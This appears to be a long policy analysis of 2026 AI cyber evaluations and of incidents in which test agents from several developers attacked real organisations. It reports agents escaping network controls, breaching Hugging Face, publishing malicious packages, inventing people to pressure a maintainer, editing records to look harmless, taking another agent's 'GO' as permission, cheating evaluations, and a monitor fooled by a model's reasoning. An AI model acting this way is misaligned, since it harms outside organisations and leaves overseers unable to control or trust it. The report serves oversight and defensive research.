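AISI spent five months building the range and expected it to defeat every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar services, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. It comes close to the "novel strategies" in OpenAI's definition.

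A setup error made the task easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will correct this and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The error does not explain the difference between Astra and Sol if both had the same advantage, but it means the test did not measure how well Astra can break in from outside.

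### How fast the length of tasks is growing

A single range shows whether a model can complete one attack. To track progress over time, AISI uses short, self-contained tasks, such as working out what a compiled program does or exploiting a website. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, using measured times for just over a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest.

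AISI defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person, and the model itself may take more or less time. A model might almost always succeed at five-minute tasks and rarely at day-long ones, so its time horizon would lie somewhere in between. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length of tasks would grow about 2.8 times at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the work of METR, a non-profit that measures AI performance on software tasks.

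Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. At a doubling every 4.7 months, the time horizon would take almost two years to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. But less than a year after Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. AISI could not tell how far beyond the trend the two models were, or whether they marked the start of a faster one, because six tasks are too few to estimate a horizon precisely and none is longer than 12 hours.

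Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because some work that experts finish quickly is still hard for a model. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that its average pass rate on AISI's expert-level tasks was 71.4%. A doubling time is useful for planning, but developers can't use it to predict whether next spring's model will be able to do a particular task.

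### How long restricted access can buy time

A developer that restricts access to a strong model gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have the same abilities. That time ends when someone releases a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download.

The lag between closed models and open-weight models with similar cyber capability has been getting shorter. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, had cyber abilities resembling those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

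If the same lag applied to Astra, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. Seven months is a short time to repair software. Project Glasswing had been running for about that long by November, when most of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. Users would also have to install any patches, and the owners of old PHP servers may never receive them.

Open models may lag further behind closed ones on the hardest attacks. The open models in Hacktron's PHP test failed where GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, and Kimi K3 rarely finished AISI's older range. Astra may also have a larger lead over open models than earlier closed models had. Even so, a developer would be unwise to count on a lag of more than a few months.

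Z.ai's release of its next model, GLM-5.3, shows that one company's restrictions do little to constrain another. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then released them under a permissive licence. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their strongest models for security work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control what people did with GLM-5.3 after release.

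Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests. Restricting access can therefore hinder defenders during the months when it is supposed to give them an advantage.

### Which way the errors run

Some errors make a model look weaker than it is, most commonly giving it too little time or computing power. To compare models from different years, AISI limits each short task to 2.5 million tokens, while its ranges allow 100 million. Because newer models gain more from a larger allowance, a low limit also makes progress look slower. Better tools or a human adviser could raise results further, and AISI considers even the Zero Energy results a minimum.

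Saturation, where models solve nearly everything in a test, has the same effect. Once two models both score close to 100%, the test cannot show how much better one is than the other. For this reason, OpenAI retired the two benchmarks it had used to identify High models. Saturation is a particular problem near a threshold, because the developer cannot use the test to rule out that a model has reached the next level.

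A model can score too high on a test if it already knows the answers. OpenAI suspected this had happened with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. On one task, Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that to run its own code. OpenAI also used a test built from 19 privately written programs, which Astra cannot have seen in training. Astra completed 99.2% of the tasks in at least one of four tries, compared with 68.7% for Sol. Memory therefore can't explain all of Astra's advantage, but this test measures how well a model understands compiled programs, not whether it can attack them.

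Cheating usually inflates scores as well. AISI found it in all of its cyber evaluations. A model may find the answer on the internet or attack the scoring system, and receive credit for a task it never did. OpenAI now runs ExploitGym offline, and Z.ai's notes on *GLM-5.3* describe blocking all but essential websites during one of its tests. Some cheating takes considerable skill, however, and an evaluator who only marks the attempt as a failure may miss that the model broke into something harder than the target.

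Tests without defenders overstate what a model could do to a well-guarded organisation. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in defences because it did not work properly in the simulation. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can defeat any hardened organisation or escape a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's view that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The test may therefore understate the danger to a company with forgotten servers that nobody monitors.

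Whether evaluators should test a model with its ordinary safeguards depends on what they want to know. With those safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit. With the access that OpenAI gives vetted defenders, it completed 92%. A release decision requires both figures, because 92% overstates what an ordinary user can get from the model, but someone who stole it or got around the safeguards could do more than the 2.4% suggests.

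Developers also evaluate their own models. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose most of the tests, ran many of them and decided what the results meant. This can bias the findings in either direction, because a company has a reason to find a model safe if it wants to release it and a reason to advertise the model's power if it wants to sell it. OpenAI reached the more alarming conclusion about Astra's ability, and AISI's later results support it. OpenAI's assurances about Astra's behaviour deserve more suspicion, because the release depended on them. Outside testers help, but they often have little time. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days with Astra and did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found to be substantial evidence either way.

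### What a model does without being asked

All the tests so far measure capability, meaning what a model can do when someone wants it to succeed. They do not measure propensity, which is how often a model does something harmful that nobody asked for. A very capable model that stays within its authorised scope may be safer to use than a weaker one that does not.

AISI tested how a pre-release version of Astra tended to behave in simulations of difficult security exercises. Each simulation was set up as if earlier attempts at the exercise had failed and internet access had been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the responses to Astra's actions, so it could not reach any live system. Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block attacks, were off.

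GPT-6 Astra completed a software supply chain attack on targets outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Such an attack inserts malicious code into software that other people use. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, but when an automatic reply told it to use its judgement, it sometimes took that as approval.

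These rates depend on both a model's propensity to attempt such an attack and its ability to complete it, so some of the difference between Astra and Sol may reflect Astra's greater skill.

OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. It gave them very hard ExploitGym tasks with a tempting but forbidden system nearby. Sol tried to break into it in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident and focused on training Astra to respect its scope, so Astra may have learned to behave well in similar situations but not in others. In a third test, which simulated 54,218 ordinary tasks from OpenAI's staff, Astra's actions raised 34 serious warnings and Sol's raised 73. Astra therefore seems to behave better than Sol in everyday work and in the situation OpenAI had prepared for, but worse in the one AISI devised.

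The main doubt about AISI's result is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it was sure nobody could be harmed, the result would be much less worrying. However, AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models attacked real systems after wrongly deciding they were simulated.

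Clearer instructions greatly reduced how often Astra went out of scope. In the results OpenAI published with the model, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12% rate is well below AISI's later 29.2%, perhaps because the two cover different scenarios or versions of the test. Even at two in 500, a company that ran a thousand exercises would expect about four attacks on somebody else's systems.

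## Why would a review limit what an AI system may do to live computers?

When Astra went outside its authorised scope in AISI's exercises, the targets were simulations, so nobody could be harmed. But earlier in 2026, AI agents from several developers had attacked real organisations during tests. Those attacks are the main reason for wanting a review, in which people with the power to refuse decide, before the work starts, what an AI system may do and under which conditions.

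Several parties can limit what an AI system may do to live computers. A developer decides before release who may use a model's strongest cyber abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra. An evaluator decides before a test what the agent will be able to reach. A university or research institute decides before a study whether its researchers may interact with computers that outsiders rely on. A system's owner decides what others may do to it before they begin work. If a security team wanted an agent to find out which photo sites use the flawed picture library, its managers could approve a search of public documents, but only a site's owner could approve sending that site a test picture.

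The argument for limiting what agents do to live systems has five premises:

1. Defenders can get much of the benefit of AI security work without touching live systems.
2. AI agents misjudge what they have permission to touch.
3. The resulting harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk, and some of it may be irreversible.
4. Agents act faster than people can supervise them.
5. Only a system's owner can authorise access to it.

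If these claims are true, anyone who wants an agent to act on a live system should have to justify it first, while analysis should need much less permission. The argument holds even if agents have no hostile aims. In every case below, the agent was trying to finish its assigned task.

### Test agents that reached real organisations

The most serious case began in OpenAI's own tests. To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI was running ExploitGym with their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and searched for answers to tasks they could not solve. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, as well as credentials for the company's messaging platform. An unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6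 Sol also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used other people's accounts on four other services.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and it reported the break-in to the police. It found no sign that the intruder had altered its public models and datasets.

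OpenAI's own alert came three days later. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the messages or understand their importance, and OpenAI restarted its tests. A reviewer with that information and the power to refuse could have prevented the restart. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July. That analysis therefore does not cover what happened in May.

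OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests.

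Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

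The two organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused in January. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident supports that complaint, because it went unnoticed for about seven months.

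Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model also compromised an outside organisation while Irregular was testing it, as did OpenAI models in a test unrelated to Hugging Face. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to a single test scenario and argues that the later disclosures do not describe separate incidents. A critic quoted by The Record replied that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident", and Anthropic's account describes three different scenarios. Either way, one evaluator's mistakes affected three developers' models, so developers can't rely solely on the company running a test to check it.

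### AISI's 122 runs

On 4 August, AISI disclosed its own incident. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

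AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so this was not an escape. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) warns against confusing an agent that acts out of scope with one that breaks out of its test environment. A review has to consider both, because a secure test environment does not stop an agent from misusing access that the evaluator gave it.

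Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. The figure varies greatly by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These percentages don't measure how likely a model is to misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access, and the public cannot get the models in that form. The agents were told to break into something, which most users never ask for, and were not told to leave real people alone. The task was also hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the agent believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope.

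The ten runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. The study shows that this behaviour is possible, but estimating how common it is would take many more runs under varied conditions. The results are most relevant to security testers who have permission to use a strong model without its usual filters, since they work under similar conditions.

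The testers took very different lengths of time to notice what their agents were doing:

| Tester | Agents acted against outsiders | Tester noticed | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From 9 July | 19 July | Monitoring of agents' reasoning in tests of its stronger models |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | From January | 24 July, and August for the January case | No internet access by default, and a stated scope in every prompt |
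| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | A specific justification for internet access, and live monitoring |

AISI was the quickest, stopping all its runs within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no person or automated system monitoring the test itself.

### How much can defenders do without live access?

Much of the defensive work described so far needs no live system. Bajaj and colleagues usually tested their agents' ideas on local copies. The picture library's maintainers can fix the faulty multiplication without knowing which photo sites use the library. Even investigating a real attack can involve only analysis. Hugging Face had AI agents study a log of more than 17,000 events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days.

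But some facts about a system can't be learned from a copy. The owner of a photo site may want to know whether its filters would stop the malicious picture, or whether its security staff would notice an intruder. A copy may have different settings or lack some of the defences, as AISI's hardened range did. Irregular similarly argues that because real attackers use the internet, an evaluation without it may not show what a model could do for them.

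This objection holds when the owner needs to know something that can only be learned by testing the live system. The owner can then permit that test, but that doesn't mean an agent should be free to try the same thing on anyone else's system. Irregular's point is a reason to let some agents download tools or look things up, but not to let them attack whatever they find. AISI gave its agents access for downloads and lookups and did not expect them to use it for attacks.

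### Do agents really misjudge their scope?

In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, but it withdrew that judgement in a later assessment. Anthropic had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion from only about 1%. The model could therefore recognise the real internet, but it seldom did so while pursuing its plan.

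Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the targets were real. Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that they might be real, but it continued the attack about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when Anthropic added an explicit statement that the computer was live on the public internet.

Some of OpenAI's agents identified their actions as probably out of bounds. One reasoned that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and continued. Another hesitated until a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A few refused to take part. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most already had the secret that the test asked for, but they had read that ExploitGym also checks how an agent gets it, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do.

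One reply is that people had described the scope badly or not at all. None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems were in scope, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement might have kept Claude off the internet. This is a fair criticism of the tests and probably explains much of what happened, but clear instructions would not have been enough. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Runs last for hundreds of turns, so an instruction at the start could have much less effect later.

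Newer models did better in a simulated version of the same incident. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well those results predict behaviour on real systems. If they are roughly right, the premise still holds for current models, though that may change.

Human testers make mistakes too, and people made several in these cases. Irregular's engineers picked a company name that matched a real website. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic checked that the models were offline. The incident reports give no rate at which hired testers go out of scope, so they don't show that agents do so more often.

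The clearer difference between AI systems and human testers is the number of attempts. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, and Irregular puts its own rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Over Anthropic's 141,006 runs, a rate that would make a human tester seem very reliable still produced three victims. No company employs people to attempt that many break-ins. Persistence also matters. Mythos 5 tried to find money for a phone number so that it could register an email address, and Anthropic says a person going to such lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise.

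The objection holds against a review that examines only the AI. Checking the network connection and the company name would have prevented most of Anthropic's incidents. Hired testers already need an authorised scope, so treating agents like people would mean giving agents one too.

### Who bears the harm, and who bears the delay?

Developers and evaluators benefit from these tests by learning what their models can do. Neither Hugging Face, nor the open-source maintainer, nor the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered had agreed to take part. Those who didn't notice the intrusion could not defend themselves or warn their customers until somebody told them.

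Most of the known damage was repairable. Companies can replace stolen credentials and rebuild servers, though this takes time and money. Losses of data are harder to reverse, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of data that has been public, and deleted records are recoverable only if the owner has a backup. Damage to physical equipment may be harder still to reverse. In Forescout's test, for example, Claude permanently disabled an industrial controller. AISI found no lasting harm from its incident, but says that in several cases such harm was narrowly avoided because someone was alert. Harm may therefore be irreversible, but the 2026 cases do not show that it usually is.

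Delay can harm outsiders as well. Attacks on PaperCut began four days after its flaws were disclosed. If a hospital's agent had to wait a week for a committee's approval to install the picture library's fix, patients' records would remain at risk during that week. Installing a fix is an action on a live system, so a blanket rule against such actions would stop defenders from fixing the flaws they had found.

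A hospital can avoid most of this delay by deciding in advance which updates an agent may install, on which servers and at what hours. It owns the machines, so it needs nobody else's consent. Limits on live action also would not slow most of the work on Anthropic's findings, because people still need to check and repair the flaws, which does not require permission to attack anything.

The objection is stronger in an emergency. When attackers are already inside an owner's network, they may do more damage during an hour's discussion than an agent's mistake would, so the owner can reasonably give the agent more freedom than usual. Reviews can also delay learning about dangerous models. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests before a release, and Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents. A developer can make up for such delays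 only if it is willing to postpone the release.

### Can people supervise agents that work this fast?

OpenAI's agents found exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and had administrator-level control of several groups of servers by 12 July. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a criminal's agent that diagnosed a failed step and tried a corrected one within 31 seconds. At that pace, an agent could make more than 50 attempts in the half hour that OpenAI now gives its staff to establish that a severe alert is false before they are expected to pause the work. Dotterrer and colleagues call this widening gap between what agents can do and people's means of governing them a "control deficit".

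Software can monitor agents as fast as they act. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim rests on a test run with hindsight, and one of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. Still, monitoring weakens the premise that supervision cannot keep up with agents, which holds for people reading along but not for every form of supervision.

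People can supervise a few large decisions even if they can't follow every command an agent runs. The operators in the GTG-1002 campaign let Claude work for hours, then took a few minutes to approve the next stage. A legitimate tester could do the same by requiring an agent to stop for approval before it moves from studying a system to entering it. The speed of agents is a reason to set limits beforehand and to require human approval where a mistake would do the most harm.

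### Owners' permission and attackers who ignore it

OpenAI could let its agents attack its own test machines, but it had no authority to let them into Hugging Face. Being able to reach a computer does not show an agent what the owner has agreed to. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its systems were reachable and its name matched. When Anthropic replayed the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A real server will seldom provide such clues, so someone has to agree with the owner on what the agent may do before it starts.

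It can seem perverse to restrain defenders when attackers act without asking permission. In July 2026, a suspected China-linked operator used AI agents against Taiwan's government for four days. Tenable, which sells security products, reports that the agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry has confirmed the attack, though the link to China rests on one security company's analysis.

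Defenders would gain little from being allowed to enter other people's computers. The attackers in Taiwan relied on weak passwords and badly configured login systems, which the government could have let its own agents look for. The limits are meant to stop defenders' tools from creating more victims, so they would be worth having even if they never slowed an attacker.

The objection is sound against limits that keep defenders from studying attacks or testing their own systems. Open-weight models tend to catch up within months, so a defender who waits long may face an attacker with equally good tools. The objection also shows that owners' consent cannot be the rule everywhere, since armed forces conduct cyber operations against adversaries who would never agree to them. The five premises do not settle whether armed forces should use AI agents for this, which is a question for governments and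 the law.

### Limits that tighten towards live systems

The argument supports stricter limits as the work gets closer to computers that people rely on:

| Work | Who could suffer from an agent's mistake | What a reviewer should require |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of code, documents or logs | Usually nobody outside the project | Little or no approval for each task |
| Tests on copies | Outsiders, if the agent can reach them | Proof of isolation and a stated scope |
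| Action on live systems | The owner, its customers and anyone connected to them | The owner's permission for particular systems and actions, and a way to stop the agent |

The 2026 incidents all began in the middle row. The testers thought the targets were simulated, but the agents reached real ones. A reviewer should therefore judge a test by what the agent could reach if it ignored the plan. If the evaluator cannot prove that a copy is isolated, or has deliberately given the agent internet access, the test needs much of the care that a test on a live system would need.

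The argument for limiting live action does not justify a ban on security analysis. During Hugging Face's investigation, commercial models' safeguards blocked requests that concerned only records from its own systems. Analysing those records could not have harmed an outsider, and a limit on live action would have allowed it. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It may be reasonable to restrict who can have a model write exploits, even on a test machine, because a person could use the finished exploit elsewhere. That restriction would need evidence about misuse by people, since an agent's poor judgement of its scope has little to do with that risk.

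## What forms do such limits take, and how well do they work?

Limits on AI security work range from checks on who may use a model to reports filed after something goes wrong. Developers have measured some effects of classifiers and written instructions. The case for most other limits rests on incidents where they were missing or failed.

| Limit | Where it acts | Who usually imposes it |
|---|---|---|
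| Verified access | Before the work starts, mainly on exploit building | The model's developer |
| Classifiers | On each request, mainly at the exploit stage | The model's developer |
| Isolated copies | On triggers and exploits | Whoever runs the test |
| Networks closed by default | Between a copy and live systems | Whoever runs the test |
| Written scope and consent | On the attack path | The target's owner |
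| Human approval | On steps that change a system | The owner or the tester |
| Logs with power to stop | On all work in progress | The tester and the developer |
| Incident reporting | After harm or a near miss | The law, or the tester's own policy |

### Verified access for defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI both let vetted defenders use abilities that they block for everyone else. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with 12 named partners, including Apple and JPMorganChase, and soon added about 40 operators of critical infrastructure, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*.

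At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz reports that some had asked for this because they feared exposing unfixed flaws and becoming targets. Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US Congress, objected that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others of an urgent risk. In May 2026 Anthropic changed the terms, and partners may now share findings, tools and code with regulators, maintainers, the press or the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure norms.

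Critics still complain that 40 to 50 organisations see what the model finds before anyone else, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. The complaint is fair, because a shared finding helps a small hospital fix one flaw but does not let it use the model to search its own software.

Two broader programmes accept applications. The tiers below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in early December 2026, and from a November help page by OpenAI on Daybreak:

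| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response and checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
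| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work, but not from Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Exploit development and penetration tests, with specialised cyber models and fewer refusals from Astra |

Daybreak grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals now need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Anthropic asks individuals for government identification. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls outgoing network traffic, and a testing firm needs proof of its work, such as an accreditation or a recent CVE credit. No Anthropic tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or physical damage.

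Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic approved about three hours after its safeguards blocked them. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed its Red Team responses.

Independent researchers, however skilled, can't apply for either company's exploit-building tier. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It also considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. These are sensible precautions against misuse, but they may exclude a defender solely because of the country they work in.

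In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues against limiting advanced cyber abilities to a few selected organisations, because it says national resilience depends on many different defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source security, and both companies also gain customers through these offers.

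Neither company has shown how many attacks its vetting prevented. The evidence that vetting restricts a valuable capability is stronger, since Astra completed 92% of OpenAI's exploit tasks with vetted access and 2.4% without it. The PHP case may be another example. DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites* reports that Calif made its first findings with GPT-5.6 Sol but used an unreleased OpenAI model to exploit them. That contradicts Calif's statement that it used only models available to anyone. If DT Next is right, a hostile expert could not have bought the same help.

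Vetting cannot stop a vetted employee who turns dishonest or an attacker who uses an open-weight model. Accounts can also be stolen, which is why the login rules are strict.

### Classifiers that refuse exploit work

Verified access depends on who the user is, while a classifier checks what they ask for. According to the security company Cycode, before October Anthropic blocked work with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, for everyone. It blocked work with both offensive and defensive uses, such as exploiting a flaw, only until it had vetted the user.

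Classifiers can be very effective against direct requests. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's filters stopped GPT-5.5 completely, but nobody tried to get around them, as persistent attackers would.

The cost is that classifiers also block defenders. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives OpenAI's own figures for how often its models complied with defenders' requests:

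| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

TechRadar could not verify these numbers. It describes the requests as code analysis and finding flaws, which Blue is supposed to support, so the test probably contained mostly higher-risk requests. Joining Blue makes almost no difference for such requests. Researchers had complained of persistent refusals even from GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model meant for them. Anthropic also warns approved users that its classifiers may still block work their tier allows.

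Organisations that expect to need trusted access to a model should apply before an attack, because applying afterwards may lose them valuable time. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme after the July break-in, by which time Hugging Face had already turned to an open-weight model for its investigation.

Another approach is to give people a model's results without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a malicious user can steer a model directly. Customers of Anthropic's scanning service choose code that they own and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. This lets many more defenders benefit from a strong model, though a list of unfixed flaws would still help an attacker who obtained it.

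The summer's incidents are weak evidence of how well classifiers work in products because, according to OpenAI, the models that attacked Hugging Face ran without the safeguards it uses for released models. Evaluators who switch classifiers off must rely on other limits to protect outsiders.

### Isolated copies and closed networks

Researchers can learn most of what they need to know about a flaw by building an exploit on an isolated copy of the program, where a failed attempt won't damage anything people rely on. But isolation depends on software, which can have vulnerabilities too. For example, OpenAI found a zero-day in another company's product that it had been running internally, and reported it to the supplier. An agent that is good at finding flaws may therefore find one in its own container, so a test of a strong model needs more than one barrier.

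A second barrier is to close the network by default, so that the agent gets no connection unless someone justifies it. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) favors "network paths that do not exist rather than paths that are merely inconvenient", because an AI attacker can work through extra steps and odd settings that would discourage a person. The advice concerns intruders, but it applies equally to a test agent that keeps looking for a way to finish its task.

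After the summer, both Anthropic and AISI began requiring testers to justify internet access. OpenAI introduced strict controls on how staff configure its infrastructure, and accepted that this would slow research. In an ordinary evaluation, the main drawback of working without internet access is that agents can't download tools. Testers can often avoid this by putting the tools on the test machine beforehand.

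Closed networks would probably have prevented several of the 2026 incidents, but this inference from past failures doesn't show how often networks that testers believed were closed have failed.

### Written scope and the owner's consent

A written scope lists the systems an agent may touch and gives everyone else a record of what it was supposed to do. Clearer instructions made Astra go out of scope far less often in AISI's exercises. But models follow instructions less reliably during long runs, and instructions may conflict with what a model has learned in training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found agents in one training run had increasingly exploited their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. Network settings should therefore also enforce the scope by blocking the agent's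 access to systems outside it.

Both access programmes rely on the owner's consent. OpenAI allows Daybreak only on systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Anthropic requires in-house and government teams applying for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These are contract conditions, and a developer can withdraw access from a user who breaks them.

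The law also depends on whether access was authorised. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar offence. An intruder can break either law without damaging anything. Legislators wrote both with human intruders in mind. A developer whose agent breaks into a company against the developer's wishes may lack the intent that the offence requires, though the company might still be able to sue.

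Researchers with good intentions have only partial legal protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw and designed to avoid harm. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a system's owner from suing. A bug bounty is safer for everyone because researchers have the owner's consent before they start. The owner publishes a standing invitation with rules for testing and pays for useful reports.

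Getting consent takes time, and it can be unclear whose consent counts. If a photo site rents its server from one company and stores its customers' albums with another, the site's owner cannot approve an attack on either company.

### Human approval of changes

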